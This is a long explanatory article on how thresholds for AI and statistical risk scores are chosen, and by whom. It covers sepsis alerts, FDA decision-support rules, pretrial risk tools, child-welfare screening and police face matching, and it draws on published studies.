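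The providers made more correct decisions with the synthesis and recommendation than without AI. The synthesis alone brought no significant improvement, but the difference between the two kinds of support wasn't significant either. With only 35 participants, the experiment therefore gives some evidence for adding a recommendation but doesn't show that information alone is inferior. Neither kind of support slowed the providers down. Some liked checking their decisions against the recommendation, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many had already formed a view. In a real emergency the patient's condition keeps changing, so designers would have to choose between an early recommendation based on little information and a later one that might come after the decision.

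AI systems can also explain their answers, as well as giving probabilities or recommendations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several aids meant to help people judge when to follow an AI system. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles for which the AI's answers were right 60% of the time. People without AI got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, whether they saw it alone or with an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities for the possible answers. People who saw probabilities scored highest, but the differences between the aids weren't significant.

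In a second experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, again with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Those who saw an explanation written by the language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 47% for those who saw the answer with probabilities. Explanations may have worked better here because a reader can check an argument step by step, while a probability shows how likely the answer is to be wrong but not where the mistake might be. Even with explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI errors.

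Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller experiment with the visual puzzles, 27 people first saw the AI's answer, which raised their accuracy from 37% to about 50%. They then saw the explanation, which raised only their confidence. All these tasks have a single right answer and penalize every mistake equally. They show how people form beliefs with AI advice, but they provide little evidence about who should set a threshold when some mistakes are worse than others.

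### When each form works better

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from differences in whether the advice was biased, whether people had private information, and whether everyone had the same costs.

A recommendation from a model that may be biased is risky, particularly when the choice is between two actions and nobody can follow it halfway. A probability from the same model would be biased too. For example, a hotline worker might see a 40% risk of violence for an African-American man and 20% for a white man after otherwise identical calls, but couldn't tell from one call that the first figure was too high. The hotline experiment supports reducing the influence of a model that nobody has checked for bias, but it gives no reason to expect that people will correct a biased number. Developers are still responsible for checking the model.

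Private information matters most in borderline cases, and it explains why the two theories of coarsening recommend opposite approaches to them. Dreyfuss and Hoong turn a borderline score into a clear yes or no, because their specialists would otherwise rely on weaker judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess prefer to give no recommendation, because their judge or doctor may know something decisive about the case. The radiology results favour withholding the AI's output in the middle range, where the probabilities did harm and the radiologists also had clinical histories that the system lacked. People with private information need the probability to combine it correctly with what they know, but the radiology results show that providing it doesn't ensure that they will.

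If the costs of mistakes differ between users, no single cut-off can suit them all. In the loan experiment, a cut-off 20 percentage points too high or too low removed the whole benefit of the signal. Letting each user choose the cut-off for their own yes-or-no signal could solve this while keeping the simplicity of a recommendation. But when Dreyfuss and Hoong asked their specialists which cut-off they would want, many chose one above 50%, although 50% was correct given the experiment's payments. The researchers suggest this is because lenders train their staff to pick out clearly good applicants. That habit may suit an employer who loses more from a default than from a refused loan, but it was wrong for this task. Users who set their own cut-off therefore need to work it out from the cost of each kind of mistake. The students who salted at 31% instead of 17% also failed to do this.

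## Who sets the threshold in medical software

A hospital alert can depend on decisions by several organisations before anyone at the bedside sees it. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, also provides a sepsis prediction model that gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

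Epic suggests a starting cut-off for its sepsis model, and each health system then chooses its own. For the model's second version, Epic recommended a score of 25 for a first evaluation, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When a patient's score reaches the cut-off, an alert prompts clinicians to consider treatment. In two children's emergency departments that used another sepsis model, the alert interrupted a nurse's work, and clinicians then called a "sepsis huddle" to discuss the patient (*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*, 2025).

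A doctor can't easily apply a personal threshold to Epic's sepsis score, because the score isn't a calibrated probability. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. They warn that a score of 60 there did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital has to compare its own past scores with patients' outcomes to find out what risk a given score corresponds to.

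### The first version at a cut-off of 6

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%, and raised about seven false alarms for every case it caught.

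Many of the 843 patients gained little from the alert because clinicians had already recognised the problem. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays to find one patient whose treatment was late.

Epic had reported better results, partly because it had counted different patients as having sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. As with the choice between predicting arrests and predicting crimes, Epic chose what to count as sepsis before anyone chose a cut-off.

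The same cut-off can also produce very different numbers of alerts. At two county emergency departments in 2023, Epic's recommended cut-off score of 6 flagged only 5% of visits. Emergency visits differ from hospital stays, but a manager who knew only the cut-off could not have predicted either figure.

### One model at four health systems

The second version came out in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each done this. To compare the systems, they found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

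| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False alarms per true alarm | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If all four had kept Epic's starting cut-off of 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of these cases and the other three would have caught more. Retraining the model locally did not put the scores on a common scale.

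The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the hospital had a blood count. Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage, so no cut-off could have caught these cases in time. Wong and colleagues left these cases out when calculating the 60%. With them included, a cut-off of 14 would have caught only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

The second version ranked patients better than the first. The usual measure of ranking is the chance that a model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first version scored 0.63 in the 2021 test. At the four health systems, the second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the first, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. TechTarget reports that in a review of 22 outside tests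 of Epic's decision-support tools, no model averaged more than 0.79.

Better ranking means fewer false alarms for the same number of cases caught. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients whom the first version flagged had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. A hospital can use the improvement to catch more cases, send fewer alerts, or do some of both, and the model can't determine which is better.

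### How alert volume and staffing affect the cut-off

Dutta and colleagues ran their retrained model without showing clinicians the scores, and worked out what different cut-offs would have done. A cut-off of 9 gave the best balance between catching sepsis and avoiding false alarms. It would have caught 82% of cases, but 21% of all patients would have reached it. That is about 250 people a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 would have had sepsis. If a nurse needed ten minutes to check each alert, the checks would take about 42 hours of nursing time a day.

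Finding the "best balance" involves a value judgement. The usual rule, Youden's index, picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In effect, this flags everybody whose risk is above the average for the group. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of all visits, so the rule sets a 2.9% threshold, which is right only if a miss is 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, so for them the same rule implies that a miss is only nine times as bad, although nobody had decided that missing sepsis was less serious in these patients. The best-balanced cut-off for this group was 18.

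The right threshold depends on staffing, because a needless check does more harm when it delays another patient's care. Suppose that on a quiet ward, missing a case of sepsis is 49 times as bad as a needless check, so a nurse should check anyone with at least a 2% risk. If the ward is short of staff and each needless check does five times as much harm, the ratio falls to about 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%. The hospital can justify this higher threshold without caring any less about sepsis. But patients with risks between 2% and 9% now go unchecked because there are too few nurses, so whoever sets the staffing budget should know how many cases the higher threshold will miss.

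Counting flagged patients can understate the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's general version, without local retraining, at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, using a cut-off of 25. When they counted each patient once, by their highest score, they found six false alarms for every true one. When they checked the scores hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alarms per true one. The second figure is closer to a nurse's experience, and Tuttle and colleagues doubt that staff could keep responding at that rate.

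To reduce the number of alerts, hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number. But in the Tufts data, it lowered the ranking measure from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which silences the alert they need later. During those eight hours, the patient in effect has no cut-off, because no score can trigger an alert.

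Raising the threshold also reduces the number of alerts, but it may not make staff more willing to follow the remaining ones. In the road-salting experiments, students didn't comply significantly more often when the aid's threshold rose from 20% to 30%, even though false alarms fell.

The cut-off should also suit the action an alert prompts. Dutta and colleagues found that acting on the model had a net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm, so the model is better suited to prompting a nurse's check than to starting antibiotics. At the cut-offs in the table, Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case starting within 12 hours, but only four to eight to catch one starting at any point in the stay. They suggest that the longer period could suit steps such as adding a patient to a watchlist. A hospital could also use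 a low cut-off for checking patients and a higher one for treating them, as doctors have separate thresholds for testing and treatment.

None of these evaluations measured whether the alerts saved lives. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% after an alert based on the Epic model was introduced. But greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

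Sepsis alerts are also harder to check than a forecast chance of frost. In most of these tests, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to order both. Some false alarms could then be recorded as correct alerts. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis after the second version replaced the first, which suggests that the switch didn't worsen this problem. But the hospitals had already been using alerts, so the finding doesn't rule out an effect of alerts in general.

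### Whose values the threshold should reflect

Even a hospital that chooses its cut-off carefully applies the same one to patients who want different things. A single cut-off may be acceptable for sepsis, since there is little time to consult the patient and most people want prompt treatment. It is harder to defend for a suspicious spot on a scan, where some patients would accept a biopsy to rule out a small risk of cancer and others would rather avoid one.

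In 2022, the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors compared three arrangements for such cases, in work summarised by Stanford HAI. In one, the maker sets a fixed threshold that the doctor doesn't see. This is simple, and a regulator can test it, but it doesn't account for what the patient wants. The threshold may also imply values that hardly anyone holds. An 80% threshold, Stanford HAI's example, would be right only if a needless follow-up were four times as bad as a missed cancer.

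In another, the patient answers a questionnaire about risk, and the AI uses the answers to set a personal threshold. The patient might say, for example, whether they would rather risk complications from treating a benign tumour than miss a malignant one. Creel and her co-authors object that this leaves out the doctor's clinical judgement. They would accept a version in which a doctor reviews the personalised recommendation, so their objection isn't to personal thresholds as such.

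Turning the answers into a number is harder. Stanford HAI suggests that a patient who dislikes treatment might have a threshold of 90% or higher. A 90% threshold implies that a needless follow-up is nine times as bad as a missed cancer, and a patient who only said they wanted to stay out of hospital probably didn't mean that. The wording of the questions could also affect the answers. Some patients will have no clear preference, so somebody still has to choose a default.

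Creel and her co-authors prefer to give the doctor the probability as well as the recommendation. The doctor can then combine the probability with clinical knowledge and the patient's wishes. Patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University also preferred versions of this approach, and rejected arrangements that left the doctor out. Most of the patient advocates the team surveyed worried that a doctor or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their scan from them. These answers are good evidence of what patients would trust, but they don't show which arrangement leads to better decisions.

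The main objection to relying on the doctor is that they may apply their own threshold instead of the patient's. They may also combine the probability badly with other evidence, as the radiologists did when they counted the same shadow twice.

### How well clinicians set their own thresholds

In mammography, radiologists' thresholds appear to vary even though there is a standard one. The standard for referring a woman for further tests is a 2% chance of cancer, according to Stanford Medicine. A study by Ross Shachter found that most of the radiologists in it referred women at around 1%, and some at around 3%. A 2% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless referral. At 1% the ratio is 99, and at 3% it is about 32.

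Regardless of her own wishes, a woman with a 1.5% chance of cancer would therefore get a referral from most of these radiologists, but not from a colleague whose threshold is 3%. The radiologists may not have chosen these thresholds deliberately. They judged each case as a whole, so someone who seems to refer at 1% may be aiming for 2% and overestimating the risk. Showing them a calibrated probability could correct an overestimate, but it wouldn't change the decisions of a radiologist who prefers to be cautious. Shachter suggests that an AI system could point out decisions worth reconsidering and leave the final decision to the radiologist.

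Clinicians would also struggle to learn the right threshold from experience. Suppose a ward doctor raises the sepsis threshold, so that the model catches 70% of cases instead of 80%. The doctor will notice the drop in alerts within days. But if the doctor sees ten new patients a week and 3% of them develop sepsis, the higher threshold will cause only about one extra miss every eight months. Even then, the doctor may not realise that the old threshold would have caught it. An individual doctor is therefore likely to raise the threshold too far, while a hospital with thousands of patients can measure both the drop in alerts and the extra misses.

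This favours letting the hospital set and publish a default threshold and explain, in words a patient can understand, how heavily it weighs a missed case against a false alarm. For a decision such as a biopsy, the doctor should also see a calibrated probability, so that doctor and patient can depart from the default together. If doctors record their reasons for departing from it, the hospital can find out whether they are following patients' wishes or their own habits.

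### The US rule on risk scores

Regulation also affects what form of advice a maker offers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions, set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that person independently review the basis for them.

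FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the third condition strictly. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that software failed it by giving "a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition". Software that gave a single recommendation also failed, but software that gave a list of options could pass. Software that reported a 20% risk of a disease therefore failed the same condition as software that told the doctor which treatment to give. This was nearly the reverse of Jeffrey's view that giving a probability leaves the decision to someone else. FDA's position had some basis, since a doctor may read a high risk score as an instruction. But it gave makers a reason to withhold the number that a doctor would need to apply a patient's threshold.

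FDA removed the statement about risk scores on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January. Under the reissued guidance, software still fails the third condition if it gives a specific output or directive. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy called *enforcement discretion*. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that this policy has the same effect for developers as an exemption, except that FDA can withdraw it.

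FDA pairs each example of such software with a similar product that it would still regulate.

| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or in hospital, from near-real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |
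| One recommended care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| One antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | The same, if the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

In the first three pairs, the regulated product supports a more urgent decision. FDA reasons that someone in a hurry has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation, which makes automation bias worse. For example, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in the FDA webinar slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, classify software as a device if it detects sepsis or stroke from patient information and alerts a health professional.

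*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that FDA supports its concern with a single article from 2004. The crisis-hotline and sepsis-treatment experiments provide newer evidence that clinicians can follow bad recommendations, but they didn't test whether urgency makes this worse. FDA's distinction is still a sensible precaution. Doctors have the least time to reconsider the cut-off when an alert is urgent, so someone should examine that cut-off beforehand.

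The law firm Covington notes that FDA has not defined "time critical" or explained how developers should judge whether only one option is "clinically appropriate". The second gap matters more for thresholds, because which option is appropriate can depend on the patient's values. In the ovarian tumour example, clinicians' thresholds for advanced surgery ranged from 5% to 40%. At a 60% risk of cancer, all of them would recommend advanced surgery, so software could give a single recommendation without hiding any disagreement. At 20%, some would recommend it and others would not, so software that gave only one answer would be choosing between their views.

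The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Decision-support software for patients or their carers still counts as a device, although FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for some of it under other policies. Covington notes that the January guidance contained no new policy for symptom checkers or health chatbots.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests. The list doesn't include the threshold or how much worse a missed case is assumed to be than an unnecessary referral. A doctor could read the full description and still not know why the software recommends a referral at a 10% risk instead of 5%.

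## Who sets the cut-off on risk scores in courts, child welfare, policing and credit

Legislatures, local committees, police chiefs and lenders set the cut-offs on risk scores. Defendants, parents reported to a child-abuse hotline and loan applicants are harmed by many of the mistakes, but they rarely have any say in the cut-off, whereas patients can at least tell a doctor how they feel about a biopsy. Researchers found that in some courts the official cut-off had little effect on what judges did. In credit, an agency can in practice determine whether someone gets a loan, even though it has no authority to refuse one.

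### From a criminal record to release conditions

US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when setting the terms of a person's release before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded its development. The tool uses nine factors covering the person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender, and its designers derived the weights for these factors from 750,000 past cases. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent crime.

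For the new-crime score, being 22 or younger adds two points and having another charge pending adds three. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and no earlier record therefore gets five of a possible 13 points, which the tool converts to a score of 4. For the missed-court score, the pending charge adds one of a possible seven points and age adds none, which converts to a score of 2.

A separate table, the release conditions matrix, turns the scores into conditions. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from APPR, an initiative that supports courts using the PSA, tells each jurisdiction to write its own matrix. The committee that writes it usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, jail and pretrial staff, police and victim services. For each pair of scores, the committee chooses the level of release it considers right for a typical person. At the lowest level, people get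 little more than reminders of their court dates. Higher levels can add regular check-ins by phone or in person. The committee decides at which level check-ins start based partly on how many staff the county has to run them.

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) says the matrix should never include detention or money bail. A judge decides after a hearing whether the law allows detention, and the matrix applies only once the judge has decided on release. APPR calls the release conditions "presumptive", meaning a starting point that the judge can depart from, and avoids the word "recommendations".

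A jurisdiction adopting the PSA has to write its matrix before it knows what the scores mean locally. Where the designers developed and tested the tool, about 90% of people with a 1 on both scales came to court and weren't arrested again, but the figure may differ elsewhere. APPR advises a jurisdiction that can't check the tool against local records beforehand to do so after a year. Until then, the committee has no local probabilities to compare its cut-offs with.

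Committees can also make exceptions. Someone with a clean record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence gets a very low score, so many jurisdictions suggest that judges consider a higher release level for such charges regardless of the score. In effect, they lower the threshold because underestimating the risk could do much more harm in these cases. APPR warns that too many exceptions would make the scores irrelevant.

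### What Kentucky's judges did with a default

In 2011, Kentucky's legislature set a rule for how judges should use a prediction they already had access to, which classed each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. From June of that year, judges had to consider the prediction, and release without money bail became the default for anyone at low or moderate risk, though judges still made the final decision.

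Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the law made little difference to how many people got out of jail. If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead it rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without money bail, and others almost none. The median judge released 37% of them this way, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time.

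The recommendation still had some influence. In June 2011, only cases below the high-risk cut-off began to receive a lenient recommendation, while the risk calculation stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk ones. Part of the rise came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. After accounting for them, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the cut-off.

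Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new from the prediction in those cases.

Albright measures how often judges set money bail, while Stevenson and Doleac measure how many defendants were released, and some defendants could already get out by paying bail. A large relative increase can also leave judges far short of always following the default. For example, a 50% increase from 25% reaches only 37.5%.

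Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. McLaughlin and Spiess's model has the same kind of incentive, because a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if they overrode advice. Suppose a judge considers a crime by someone they released four times as bad as needless money bail, partly because of the public criticism. The judge's threshold for setting money bail is then 20%. If an official recommendation to release makes that mistake only twice as bad for the judge, the threshold rises to 33%. A defendant whose risk the judge estimates at 25% would face money bail before the reform but not after it. So the legislature can change a judge's threshold without taking away the judge's authority to set it.

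Judges in Virginia responded even less to the tool that the state's legislature had requested for diverting low-risk offenders from prison or jail. After the state adopted it in 2002, the diversion rate among eligible offenders went from 34% to 33%. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac point to judges' interest in keeping their jobs. Kentucky elects its trial judges and Virginia's legislature appoints them, and voters are more likely to notice a released defendant who commits a crime than a harmless one who stays in jail. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, jail populations fell sharply after the state introduced risk assessment. But New Jersey changed much of its bail system at the same time, so we can't tell from its experience how much the appointments mattered.

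### Overrides that move the cut-off and overrides that change the order

A judge who overrides a recommendation may prefer a different cut-off, or may think that the software has misjudged this defendant. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) distinguish the two by comparing the judge's choices with the software's at the same release rate. If the judge differed only in the cut-off, both would release the same defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 later miss court or get arrested. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested, the judge has chosen the wrong people to release, however many ought to be released.

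Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the court's rota, which assigned cases to about 60 judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released some people whom strict judges would have detained, and their behaviour gives some indication of what similar detained defendants would have done.

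A study of a large mid-Atlantic city covered October 2016 to March 2020. The city's own tool recommended detention for anyone with the top score of 6 for new crime and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain. They still responded to the cut-off, as shown by a drop of nearly 14 percentage points in the release rate between scores of 5 and 6.

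Most of the overrides made decisions worse. In the 2023 version of the paper, Angelova and colleagues report that judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with following the scores and releasing the same share of defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

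The better judges used information that the software lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

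One objection is that judges may care more about some offences than others. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* reports that judges who depart from recommendations often penalise criminal history and serious charges more than the tool does. A judge may sensibly choose to detain people charged with violent crimes at a lower risk, rather than be predicting badly. But Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. All of these measures still rely on arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol.

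These results are a reason to let the court set the cut-off, by deciding what share of defendants to release, and let the software rank defendants to choose which ones. That would lose the contribution of the best judges, unless the court could identify them and let them override the software. Their recorded characteristics differ little from their colleagues', except that they are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The court would also have to agree on one release rate. Each judge keeps their own rate in the comparison, but a defendant's freedom shouldn't depend on which judge is on duty.

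### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. The judicial officer saw the scores and a recommendation in a random half of the hearings. A local formula produced the recommendation by combining the scores with the county's policies, values and resources. It could recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no payment. The matrix that APPR now describes cannot recommend cash bail.

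Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 first arrests. Because they could calculate the recommendation in every case, they could also see how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation the judge hadn't been shown. These figures come from the counts in their 2024 preprint.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
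|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation of cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Followed a recommendation of a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Imposed cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendation changed the judge's decision on cash bail in a small share of cases, but hardly changed how many people got it. The county's formula would have imposed it on 36% of defendants. The judge in effect kept a higher threshold than the county's and used the recommendation only to adjust how defendants ranked by risk.

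The judge's decisions were no more accurate with the recommendation than without it. Following the formula automatically would have led to significantly more needless cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the formula under different assumptions about how bad needless cash bail is relative to a new crime after release. The judge was clearly better if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had also suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless the county considered misconduct very harmful.

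The software did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but worse than the judge in Dane County, and part of the difference may come from the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the software at the same release rate, so a harsh cut-off couldn't make the software look worse. The Dane County comparison used the formula's own cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's, so the formula was bound to produce more false alarms unless its ranking was much better.

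The PSA also seems to have ranked people poorly there. According to the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, so no cut-off on that score could have predicted well who would miss court.

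The final report found that the scores changed some decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% were released on a signature bond when the officer saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the officer didn't. Most of that difference came from more people being given bail of $500 or less. Yet 28% of people in the PSA group were involved in new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. Time in jail, missed court dates and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

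Griffin and colleagues suggest that bail itself may not have worked. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently because of the bail decision, while the rest would offend or not regardless. How well bail works also affects the threshold for imposing it. Suppose a new crime does five times as much harm as imposing cash bail. If bail prevented every such crime, the threshold would be 20%. If it prevents only one in five, the threshold is 1 / (0.2 × 5), or 100%, so cash bail is never worth imposing for this purpose, however accurate the score is. A committee that argues over the cut-off may be overlooking the more important question of whether the action does any good.

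Dane County's result is fairly typical. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that such tools have changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only slightly, if at all.

### A hotline where high scores are mandatory

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its software a stronger role. When somebody reports that a child may be at risk, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate, which staff call "screening in". Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given the worker a score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records on the family. The score ranks cases by the predicted chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years, which isn't the same as the chance that someone is harming the child. Each step on the scale covers about a twentieth of cases.

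The county also set a cut-off near the top of the scale. If a family scored above it, the worker had to screen them in unless a supervisor approved an exception. This made it harder to wrongly dismiss a high-scoring report than to wrongly screen one in.

A fault in the tool then created a natural experiment. It miscalculated some inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high for some families and too low for others, and researchers could later work out what the scores should have been. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it, but that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. In their first report of this work, in 2020, they found that this held even when departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

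The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history themselves, so a score that was far too high for that family would look odd. They would have had more trouble noticing a consistent error across many families, like the bias in the crisis-hotline experiment. The finding also concerns averages, so faulty scores still determined whether some families were investigated.

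Workers and supervisors kept some control over the decision, even though the cut-off officially took it away from the worker, and they used that control more when the score was wrong. A hotline that removed the exception would have lost this protection against wrong scores.

### The dispute over police face matching

Face-matching software compares two images and gives a similarity score. Police use it live, to look for people on a watchlist in a crowd, and retrospectively, to search a database for a face from a crime scene. In both cases somebody has to choose the score at which the software reports a possible match. A similarity score isn't the probability that two images show the same person, so a cut-off of 0.6 in one system may not be as strict as 0.6 in another.

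In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that a National Physical Laboratory review had found bias in the retrospective facial recognition search of the Police National Database. The system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher cut-off for matches, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained of fewer "investigative leads".

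The council's documents, quoted in Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access*, show that the share of police forces' searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Techdirt, which is hostile to the police position, argues that the lost matches were probably the poor ones.

The case for the lower threshold is that a possible match is only a lead. An officer can look at the photographs and discard a bad match in minutes, while a suspect the software never suggests may go free. But officers may not discard bad matches, particularly if they are prone to automation bias, and the person harmed is then someone unconnected to the case. Under the lower threshold, that person is more likely to be a woman or Black.

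The percentages don't show which threshold is better, because they count the matches the software suggested, not how many were right. The higher threshold would remove all the possible matches from 420 of every 1,000 searches. Suppose 21 of those 420 searches would have led to the right person and 399 only to wrong ones. The lower threshold would then be justified only if missing a suspect was at least 19 times as bad as pursuing a wrong match. A detective and a person wrongly matched would probably disagree about that ratio, but only the police had a say in choosing the threshold.

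The laboratory's evaluation came out on 5 December 2025, alongside a government consultation on police use of the technology, according to a statement that day from the association of police and crime commissioners, who are elected to oversee the police (APCC, 2025). The Home Office responded that it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests. Better software would ease the conflict, since it allows fewer wrong matches for the same number of right ones, but somebody would still have to choose its cut-off.

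Live systems have caused less trouble on this point. Computer Weekly reported that the National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police and found no significant difference between ethnic groups or genders at a threshold of 0.6. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts at that threshold in 2024–25 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. The ten errors were 0.5% of the alerts, though POST reports them as a false positive rate of 0.0003%. Neither figure includes people on a watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert.

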